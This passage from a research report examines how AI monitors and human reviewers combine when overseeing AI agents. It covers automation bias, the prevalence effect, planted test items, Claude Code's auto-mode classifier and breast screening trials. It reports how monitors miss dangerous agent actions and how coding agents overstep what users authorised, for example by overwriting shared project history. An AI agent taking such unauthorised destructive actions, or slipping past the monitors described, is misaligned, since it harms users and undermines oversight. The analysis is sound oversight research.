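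Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% and 64.5%. But the errors moved a great deal:

| | People's accuracy where the model was wrong | Implied error correlation with the model |
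|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 36.7% | 0.39 |
| Sonnet's suggested answers | 20.6% | 0.62 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 36.2% | 0.41 |
| Gemini's smaller questions | 21.8% | 0.68 |

When people had a model's help, their errors overlapped with that model's errors about as much as a second model's would have. If the errors of the engineer in the coding example shifted this far towards the screen's, with no change in overall accuracy, the serial rule would raise about 140 false alarms a week.

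In the safety tasks, people without help accepted 10.3% of the unsafe detailed plans for the household robot. They accepted 18.8% with suggested answers and 15.1% with smaller questions. Accuracy on safe plans improved, which suggests that the help made people more willing to approve plans of both kinds.

These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected each condition in a separate study and have no record of assigning raters at random, and only 11 people judged the robot tasks without help. Some of the difference could therefore reflect who took part. Still, the pattern is the same for both forms of help, and individual items show how it can happen. In one, the trading agent disclosed the insider tips to its manager, so its report was not deceptive. All three raters without help judged it correctly. Sonnet offered both "deceptive", with a plausible reason, and "not deceptive"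 as possible answers. All three raters who saw these answers wrongly chose "deceptive", and they were less confident than the raters without help.

Including the right answer in a list of alternatives generally helped raters little. On lie detection, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another on its list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one.

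### Trials of wrong advice to doctors

Experts make the same kind of mistake. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors.

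NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians who received flawed AI advice scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment, and 18 points lower on naming the right diagnosis first. The advice was optional, but about 70% chose to use it.

The trial had no group without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of whatever benefit good advice would have brought. The trial shows that physicians' accuracy depends on the quality of the advice even after training, but not whether flawed advice made them less accurate than they would have been alone.

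An earlier experiment, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger drop. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy was about 80% when the suggested rating was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among the inexperienced, 25% among the moderately experienced and 46% among the very experienced. Radiologists might soon stop trusting a real system that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures probably overstate the effect in daily practice. They do suggest that experience partly protects reviewers from following a wrong AI, which is a reason to expect a security engineer to defer less than a Prolific rater.

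Doctors can also give AI too little weight. A report on the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team. The AI was better than most of them at reading chest X-rays, yet using it didn't improve their average accuracy, because they gave its output less weight than it deserved. A company can't predict from the literature alone whether its reviewers will trust the screen too much or too little. Both mistakes waste information, but only too much trust makes the reviewer's errors overlap more with the screen's.

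### Which information to show a reviewer

Of these studies, Jain and colleagues tested this question most carefully. They split their raters into ten groups. One group worked alone, and the other nine saw different parts of the model's output. The results below are for individual raters on the 280 sentences the model was unsure about.

| What raters saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
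|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Clearly worse than with nothing |
| The same, with the model's confidence | 84% | Clearly worse than with nothing |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that improved raters' accuracy when the model was right without lowering it when the model was wrong, where the small rise could easily be chance. Adding the model's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the model was right but also led raters to accept its mistakes, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Warning raters that the model might be wrong did not prevent this, and showing them its confidence score didn't either, although the score was fairly accurate and low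 for every one of these sentences.

The evidence probably worked because a quotation from a reliable website can lead a rater to the correct verdict even when the model misread it. In the coding example, the screen could show the engineer the commands that led to a flag without explaining why they look harmful. Even then, a serial reviewer would know that the screen had flagged the session.

In a later round, showing raters evidence no longer made a clear difference on the uncertain sentences. By then, the accuracy of unassisted raters across all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Showing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters significantly worse overall. A team that designs an interface for new reviewers should therefore test it again once those reviewers have experience.

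Breaking a task into parts carries a different risk, that the parts may leave out what the review is meant to check. When GPT-5-mini divided up conversations in Xu and colleagues' study, its questions for raters covered the subject matter, such as gardening advice, rather than whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. This kind of help produced gains of 10 to 25 points on three other datasets but none on the three that tested for deception.

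### Who should answer first?

A reviewer who commits to a verdict before seeing the model's verdict can't copy it. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians worked through difficult cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Some saw the model's opinion first. Others wrote down their own diagnoses, gave them to the model, read its response and could then revise their answers.

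| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary reference sources | 75% |
| Physician first, then model | 82% |
| Model first, then physician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Physicians scored clearly higher with AI than without it, whether they answered before or after seeing the model's opinion. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, and neither clearly differed from the model alone. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored almost nine points higher than those who answered first. So answering first did not make physicians more accurate in this trial. This isn't surprising when the model is better than the physicians, because following it more closely raises their average score. The trial wasn't designed to measure how many of the model's errors each group caught, which matters most for oversight.

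It did find overlap in the other direction. The researchers had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it apparently followed the physician anyway. Amoei and colleagues report a later analysis of 58 cases, in which the model's answer included every diagnosis on the physician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first.

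A company that asks a model to double-check its engineers' verdicts could run into the same problem, and telling the model to think independently may not prevent it. Hiding the first verdict from the second judge is safer. Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals have clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the model's, and send any disagreement to a second clinician instead of letting either judgement override the other.

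## How does a queue of flagged outputs change the reviewer's accuracy?

The formulas assume that the engineer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% wherever the sessions come from. But about one session in 11 is bad in the screen's queue, compared with one in 100 in the full stream. An engineer who spends weeks on the queue may come to expect bad sessions and start flagging on weaker evidence. That would raise the engineer's sensitivity and lower their specificity, even if their skill at reading logs stayed the same.

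### Discrimination and criterion

*Signal detection theory* separates these two parts of a yes-or-no judgement. Suppose each session leaves the engineer with an impression of how suspicious it is. Bad sessions usually look more suspicious than good ones, but the two groups overlap. *Discrimination* is the distance between the two groups, and the *criterion* is the level of suspicion at which the engineer flags a session. (Psychologists often call discrimination "sensitivity", which has a different meaning here.)

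If the impressions in each group follow bell curves of equal width, discrimination, written d′, is

d′ = z(sensitivity) + z(specificity)

where z(80%), for example, is the number of standard deviations above the average that 80% of a bell curve lies below. For the engineer, d′ is 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9. For the screen, with its 95% and 90%, it is 1.64 + 1.28, which is also about 2.9. So the two tell bad sessions from good ones equally well. The engineer is the "specific" judge in this example only because the engineer wants more evidence before flagging.

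How much evidence to ask for depends on how common bad sessions are and how much a miss matters. The engineer should flag a session if the impression it gives is more typical of bad sessions than of good ones by at least this factor:

required factor = (good sessions per bad session) / (number of false alarms as harmful as one miss)

In the full stream there are 99 good sessions per bad one. A sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% correspond to a required factor of 5.8, which is right for an engineer who considers a miss as bad as 17 false alarms. In the queue there are 10.4 good sessions per bad one, so the factor for the same engineer falls to 0.6. If the engineer adjusted fully, their sensitivity in the queue would be about 95% and their specificity about 90%, almost the same as the screen's.

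This calculation assumes that flagged sessions are no harder to judge than the rest. If the same sessions are difficult for both the screen and the engineer, the engineer's discrimination (d′) is lower in the queue. The last two rows of the table use the earlier error correlation of 0.25, which reduces d′ in the queue from 2.9 to about 2.1.

| Engineer's criterion in the queue | Bad sessions caught | False alarms | Share of flags correct |
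|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, independent errors | 76 | 20 | 79% |
| Fully adjusted, independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Unchanged, correlation of 0.25 | 78 | 124 | 39% |
| Fully adjusted, correlation of 0.25 | 85 | 210 | 29% |

With independent errors, the adjustment adds 14 catches and 80 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if a miss is worse than about six false alarms. It also means a company can't count on the reviewer to stay specific. A company that put the engineer after the screen mainly to avoid suspending harmless agents would wrongly suspend five times as many as the formula predicts.

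### Experiments with rare targets

People do change their criterion in this way. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for banned objects in simulated baggage. When the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016). This is called the *prevalence effect*, and it also works in the other direction. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier on Security, 2010) quotes an experiment in which false alarms rose when 98% of bags contained a target.

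*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a search in which 40% to 60% of images had a target with one in which 30% or fewer did, usually 2% to 5%. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies found larger effects than big ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished. Professionals shifted about as much as novices.

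The best evidence from real work comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough to keep the share of cancers at about 1%. Six of the 14 radiologists later read all 100 in one sitting, so half of the mammograms in that session showed cancer.

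| | Normal work, about 1% cancers | Single sitting, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be chance, but the difference in misses is too large to be. Of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed during normal work, all six readers found the same seven in the later sitting, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. Prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists also knew that the later sitting was a test. Evans and colleagues argue that this knowledge should, if anything, have made the radiologists less careful, because no patient depended on the result.

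*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) studied conditions closer to those of a screened queue. It used 758 old mammograms from a Swedish hospital, half from women who had a cancer diagnosis within two years, and compared the original decisions with those of three radiologists who read the enriched set. Nobody told the radiologists how many cancers to expect.

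| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Enriched set | 81% | 67% |
| Enriched set, with AI support | 75% | 86% |

A change of criterion can explain only part of that fall in specificity. On the bell-curve model, raising sensitivity from 61% to 81% by changing only the criterion would have left specificity at about 94%. The three radiologists probably also discriminated less well, because they didn't have the earlier images and patient histories that the original readers had.

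The AI support partly reversed this shift in the readers. The researchers used a threshold from an earlier study, which matched the AI's specificity to that of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and the readers moved towards the AI's verdicts. An oversight team could use the same effect to keep a reviewer specific, but following the model would make the reviewer's errors overlap with the model's. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, found that even a plain yes-or-no message from a computer increased both misses and false alarms when the message was wrong. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), warnings that the computer could be wrong reduced false alarms, but reduced misses only when cancers were common.

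### How far reviewers adjust

Evans's radiologists adjusted much less than they should have in theory. When the share of cancers rises from 1% to 50%, the required factor should fall 99-fold. Their error rates imply that it fell only about twofold, which is a sixth of the full adjustment on a logarithmic scale. The readers in the Swedish study made about half of the full adjustment. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that full adjustment is an upper limit. In the coding example, an engineer who made a sixth of the adjustment would catch 79 bad sessions with 27 false alarms, and one who made half of it would catch 85 with 47.

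Assuming bell curves of equal width may also overstate how much the adjustment helps. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) reports a test of 71 professional airport screeners who searched bags for an hour on two occasions, once with threats in one bag in eight and once with threats in half of them. Their errors didn't fit curves of equal width, because their impressions of bags with threats varied more than their impressions of bags without them. If the same is true of coding sessions, an engineer whose specificity fell to 90% would have a sensitivity of about 91%, and the pair would catch 86 bad sessions instead of 90.

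The screeners in that test knew the share of threats in advance, but their criterion still shifted for the first 20 minutes before settling. So telling engineers that 9% of the queue is bad may have less effect than letting them work through it.

In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, people who learned after every image whether they had been right shifted their criterion considerably more than people who didn't. Without feedback, the shift can disappear or even reverse. When people sort single items into categories and one category becomes rare, they may start to include doubtful cases in it. Deciding from a log whether an agent misbehaved may be closer to that kind of sorting than to searching an X-ray for a gun.

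Engineers usually get feedback only on the sessions they flag, which someone then investigates and may find harmless. An engineer who learns only about false alarms has a reason to require more evidence before flagging, whatever the share of bad sessions in the queue.

The direction of the shift also depends on which sessions the company used to measure the engineer's accuracy. The calculation above assumed that the company measured the 80% and 98% on the full stream. If it measured them on a test set in which half the sessions were bad, the queue would have a smaller share of bad sessions than the test set, and the engineer would become more reluctant to flag. If the engineer adjusted fully, the pair would catch only 49 bad sessions, with two false alarms. A company should therefore test its reviewers on a set with about the same share of bad outputs as the queue.

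### Alarm fatigue, workload and long sessions

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency to dismiss alarms after too many false ones. In the coding example, ten of every 11 flags are false, so an engineer could easily get used to clearing them after a glance. Expecting every session to be harmless makes the engineer's criterion stricter, which increases misses but reduces false alarms. Skimming the logs also reduces discrimination, which can increase both.

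The airport studies measured workload and time on task, not the effect of false alarms, so they are only indirect evidence about alarm fatigue. European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes at the X-ray machine, and American screeners have worked under a 30-minute limit whose origin is unclear, according to Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015). Buser thinks the European limit probably comes from laboratory studies in which people watched for a faint signal. After 15 to 20 minutes, they missed more signals, raised more false alarms and reacted more slowly.

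Professional baggage screeners show a different pattern. In the hour-long test, their discrimination did not decline, with or without breaks, though those without breaks reported more distress. In a four-month field study, 22 screeners at a European airport could work for up to an hour at a time but chose to stop after 35 minutes on average. They examined about 250,000 images, including more than 6,000 into which software had inserted a threat. Their detection rate fell over a session only when they examined many images per minute. They also worked faster as the session went on and sent fewer bags for a manual search. They seem more likely to have adopted a stricter criterion for flagging bags, to save effort, than to have lost skill.

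Pace may therefore matter more than the length of a session. If one engineer reads the whole queue of 1,085 logs in a 40-hour week, each log gets about two minutes. Lowering the screen's threshold until its specificity is 80% would lengthen the queue to 2,078 logs, leaving just over a minute for each. It would also reduce the share of bad sessions in the queue from 8.8% to 4.7%. Having less time per log and seeing a smaller share of bad sessions both push the engineer towards clearing more sessions. The earlier table of thresholds showed three more catches at the lower threshold, but that figure was calculated with the engineer's accuracy held constant, so the real gain could easily be zero or negative.

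A reviewer who moves from an unfiltered stream to a queue of flagged outputs is most likely to become more willing to flag when the queue is short, many of its outputs are bad, and there is enough time to review each one. A long queue of mostly false alarms, a fast pace and feedback only on wrongly flagged outputs all tend to make the reviewer less willing to flag. Most real queues combine conditions of both kinds, so a company has to measure its reviewers' accuracy in the queue itself.

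### Thirteen rejected errors in clinical notes

A study of medical notes shows how hard that is without outputs whose true status is known. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial AI "scribes", which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's notes. The scribes wrote 565 notes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations. An AI model then searched the notes for errors and proposed 13,678, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to check. A panel of AI models, told to reject any candidate they reasonably could, confirmed 618. These included a telephone consultation written up as a physical examination and an invented aspirin allergy.

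Two clinicians checked samples of the confirmed errors. Mixed in with them, without labels, were candidates that the panel had rejected.

| | Confirmed errors endorsed | Rejected candidates endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician on the research team | 20 of 21 | 9 of 9 |
| Independent clinician | 12 of 12 | 4 of 4 |

The clinicians between them endorsed all 13 planted items. As Fox and colleagues say, the results can't show whether nearly all the candidates were real errors or whether clinicians accept whatever they are asked to check.

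The same ambiguity affects any reviewer's record. The share of flags that a reviewer endorses is

share endorsed = sensitivity × share of flags correct + (1 − specificity) × share of flags wrong

The clinicians endorsed 32 of the 33 confirmed errors, or 97%. A perfect reviewer would produce that figure if 97% of the panel's findings were correct, but so would a reviewer who endorsed 97% of everything. Planted items can distinguish the two, because a perfect reviewer would reject the flag on every planted item that has no error.

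But nobody knew whether these 13 were fine. The panel could reject a candidate as unimportant or as normal practice in note-taking, even if the note was wrong. When Fox and colleagues gave the same model the same evidence with a more lenient instruction, the share of candidates it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. At least three quarters of the candidates that failed the strict review must have passed the lenient one. The clinicians may have applied a standard closer to the lenient one. The experiment also shows that a company can move an AI reviewer's criterion a long way by rewording its instructions.

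If all 13 items had been free of errors, the reviewer would have been wrong to endorse the flags on every one, and their specificity would almost certainly be below about 21%. A set this small can reveal a reviewer who accepts every flag, but not subtler problems. An engineer reviewing 13 harmless sessions would wrongly flag 0.3 of them on average with a specificity of 98%, and 1.3 with a specificity of 90%. With 100 harmless sessions, the averages would be 2 and 10, which are much easier to tell apart.

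### Planting items in the queue

Airports have long used planted items to measure how often reviewers catch real problems. Their software inserts images of fictional threats into 1% to 4% of real bags and records whether the screener notices. At one airport, screeners who found more of these were also better at catching people who tried to smuggle real weapons through as a test. Buser estimates that a moderately reliable score requires about 100 planted threats per screener. At that airport, the number needed rose from 92 to 205 over four years as screeners found more of the threats and their scores became more alike. She therefore recommends replacing some of the images regularly.

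These threats measure only sensitivity, so a screener who called every bag dangerous would get a perfect score. To measure specificity, the company in the coding example would also have to plant sessions it knows are harmless.

Planted items can also change the behaviour they measure. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which airport screeners examined five sets of bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners found a larger share of them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth.

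Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among similar shapes. Only 10% of the 250 ordinary trials had a T. Adding 50 trials with feedback helped the students find more of the ordinary targets without raising more false alarms. Scattering the added trials throughout the task worked as well as grouping them. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the students improved mainly at finding the kind that the researchers planted most often. An engineer who often sees planted data leaks might therefore get better at finding leaks but no better at noticing deleted files.

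Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

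The choice of planted items also affects the mix of the queue. Adding 100 bad sessions to the 1,085 would nearly double the share of bad ones, from 8.8% to 16.5%, and could make the engineer more willing to flag. Adding 100 harmless sessions would lower the share only to 8.0%, so a test of specificity changes the engineer's expectations much less.

The harmless sessions should resemble those that the screen wrongly flags, since these are the ones the engineer has to clear. Past flags that a thorough investigation found to be false are a good source. Sessions that earlier engineers cleared at a glance are probably the easy ones, so using them would overstate the engineer's specificity.

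## What have two-stage reviews achieved when measured as a whole?

Separate measurements of a screen and a reviewer only roughly predict how they perform together, because their errors overlap and reviewers behave differently when working through a queue. A few organisations have measured the combined result. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's checks on its coding agent and from breast cancer screening.

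### Two machine stages in series

By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve its commands before it ran them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a replacement in which a model checks each action instead. Low-risk actions, such as reading a file, skip the check. For other actions, the model first gives a one-word verdict, under instructions to block if in doubt. If this first stage flags the action, the same model examines it again, reasoning step by step. The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it, so this is the serial rule, with a sensitive judge before a more specific one.

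| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage's own rates follow from these figures. Out of 10,000 harmless actions, the first stage flags 850 and the second clears 810 of those, or 95%. Out of 1,000 dangerous actions, the first stage would flag 934 and the second would confirm 830 of those, or 89%. The second stage confirms 96% of the synthetic leaks that the first stage flags.

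These rates apply only to actions that the first stage flagged. If the second stage examined every action, its sensitivity would be between 83% and 90%, because it could catch at most another 6.6% that the first stage missed. Anywhere in that range, it is less sensitive than the first stage. As the theory predicts, the two stages together produce far fewer false alarms and more misses than the first stage alone.

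The figures for misses are uncertain because Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test. A miss rate of 17% means nine of the 52, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The second stage accounts for five or six of those misses. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to decide how strict the first stage should be, which may make that stage look better than it is. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused something or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set contains no dangers that everybody overlooked.

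The second stage adds some misses, but it removes enough false blocks for the agent to work unattended. If one checked action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second stage would remove about 780 false blocks for every miss it added. A miss could mean a deleted production database, while a single false block does little harm because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. A cautious company might therefore prefer the first stage alone if false blocks didn't add up. The system stops and turns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A harmless session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages.

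In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had authorised the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not asked it to overwrite the shared history of the project. The user knows what the request was meant to cover, so they should be a better judge of these cases than the same model taking a second look. But users accepted 93% of the permission prompts they saw.

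### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared the classifier with people directly. An outside research company hired 1,053 paid testers for what they knew only as a coding study. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ever ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier. The published totals are enough to rebuild the full table:

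| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

From this we can work out what each rule would have caught:

| Rule | Dangerous commands caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serial (both must object) | 137 | 13.0% |
| Person alone | 143 | 13.6% |
| Classifier alone | 937 | 89.0% |
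| Parallel (either may object) | 943 | 89.6% |

The error correlation is about 0.09, which is high for two judges with such different miss rates, since theirs can't exceed 0.14. But the serial rule fails because people rarely objected to anything, and the overlap in errors hardly matters. The rule would have caught 127 commands with independent errors and 143 with the greatest possible overlap.

The parallel rule barely improves on the classifier alone, because people refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. Someone would have to read every prompt to add those six refusals.

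In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of permission prompts. The testers seem to have refused the dangerous commands more readily than users refuse typical ones, so they probably weren't approving entirely at random, though these are different groups of people. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, as their attention faded. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the experiment measures only sensitivity.

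It is also weak evidence of how a reviewer would do when working through a queue of flagged actions. The testers saw each command as one more routine prompt, with no sign that a model had flagged it, and only one prompt per session was dangerous. They worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. A security engineer who knows that the classifier has blocked a command, and whose job is to decide whether the block was correct, would surely confirm more than 15% of the correct blocks. A company would need to know how many more before letting people overrule the classifier. Anthropic was also testing its own product when it wanted to make that product the default.

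The classifier's 89% also applies only to these commands, which were clearly dangerous. The earlier version of the system caught 83% of real dangerous actions, in which the agent had usually gone too far while trying to be helpful.

Auto mode mixes several rules. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent may ask the user for permission, and the user's approval overrides the block. The rule for those actions is serial. But under Anthropic's rules, the classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the company, even at the user's request. To run one, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command by hand. This resembles the "believe the extreme" rule, although Anthropic defines the extreme by the type of action rather than by a score.

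Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, based on how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Harm in real sessions is closer to what a company cares about than results from a test with planted commands. But users chose their own mode, and people who let an agent run unattended may give it different work. The comparison also leaves out unflagged sessions.

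Better information helped the classifier more than human approval would have. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether the code repository was public, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In the set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment suggests that this advice works only if users review those changes much more carefully than most people review a permission prompt.

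### Three ways to add AI to breast screening

Breast cancer screening is the largest field test of AI combined with expert readers. Its combination rules also apply to reviews of agent logs and written answers, and perhaps so does the way experts respond to a machine's flags. The error rates don't apply, because the readers in breast screening judge X-ray images.

In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either sees something suspicious, a *consensus discussion* between radiologists usually decides whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. This is the parallel rule followed by the serial rule, since either reader can start a discussion and the radiologists in it must then confirm the suspicion. Recalling a healthy woman is a false alarm. The clearest sign of a miss is an *interval cancer*, which appears after a normal result and before the next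 screening.

Three large studies added AI to this process at different points.

| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany | ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Decides whether one or two radiologists read the image, and marks suspicious areas | Tags images as normal, and warns a radiologist who has cleared a very suspicious one | Replaces one of the two first readers |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7 | 4.7 and 4.5 |
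| Recalls per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 20.9 and 19.4 | 37.4 and 38.3 | 28.0 and 29.3 |
| Change in first readings by people | 44% fewer | None required | 50% fewer |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women, with AI and without | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not known at publication | Design allows no comparison |

All three found more cancers with AI than two radiologists found without it, which is a demanding comparison.

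MASAI provides the strongest evidence because it randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the two methods. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, about a tenth of the total. The AI never clears or recalls anyone, and its score only determines how many radiologists read an examination, so the rule is neither serial nor parallel.

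Screening found 338 cancers from 1,110 recalls in the AI group and 262 cancers from 1,027 recalls in the control group. That leaves 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without. With AI, screening therefore found 76 more cancers and recalled only seven more healthy women, while radiologists did about 48,000 fewer readings. The trial can't show how much of the gain came from distributing the readings better and how much from the marks on the images, because the AI group had both.

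*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) followed the same women to count missed cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial rules out an increase of 20% or more with AI, the limit its designers had set in advance. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

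Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, yet that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the trial divided the women at random, about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Many of the other 65 or so cancers in the control group were probably still undiagnosed when the count ended, and some might never have caused symptoms. The published sensitivities count only interval cancers as misses, so they leave out these undiagnosed cancers. But most of the extra cancers in the AI group were invasive, and about half of the extra early-stage ones that had not yet spread into nearby tissue were of the most aggressive grade. This suggests that the AI did more than find harmless tumours.

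PRAIM was much larger, with 461,818 women at 12 sites, but it was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Some used it for the images it had tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest. The results in the table are statistical estimates adjusted for these choices. The AI group had fewer recalls than the control group only after this adjustment. Before it, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 and the control group had 38.4. Checks by Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the adjustment worked, but the claim that AI did not increase recalls depends on it.

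PRAIM also shows what people find among the items that a screen clears. In the AI group, the software tagged 154,891 examinations as normal. Radiologists still read them all, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers, about one per 7,700 examinations. About one in six of the other recalls in that group led to a cancer diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the images tagged as normal. The programme would have needed 57% fewer readings and recalled 15% fewer women than standard screening, and its advantage in cancers found would have shrunk only from 17.6% to 16.7%. However, the radiologists could see the "normal" tag and spent less time on those images, so they may have missed some cancers.

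### An AI screen with experts only on the flags

Among these studies, ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to a sensitive screen followed by a specific reviewer (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI read the mammograms of 55,581 women, each without seeing the others' verdicts. If any of the three flagged an image, two radiologists discussed it with access to all the verdicts. Because every flag led to a discussion, the researchers could work out what each combination of first readers would have achieved.

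| First readers | Images discussed | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The third row shows serial review with the AI as the screen. Compared with two radiologists, it finds four fewer cancers, a difference that could be due to chance, and recalls 47% fewer women. It also saves nearly all the reading. Serial review needs about an eighth of the radiologists' time, assuming, as Dembrower and colleagues do, that a discussion takes as long as five ordinary readings.

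Better published results for this arrangement are hard to find, but nobody ran it on its own. Radiologists had already read every image, and the people in the discussion knew what their colleagues had decided. Of the 246 cancers that the AI flagged, a radiologist had also flagged 227. In a serial system, the experts in the discussion would have only the AI's opinion and might dismiss some of those 227.

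The number of cancers found also doesn't show how dangerous they are. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, used AI alongside two radiologists to screen 15,356 German women. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were of a relatively slow-growing type. The AI missed 13 cancers that radiologists caught, including four of the particularly aggressive triple-negative type. With so few cases, this may not be a general pattern. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI alone led to about as many diagnoses of large or spreading cancers (78) as two radiologists did (77).

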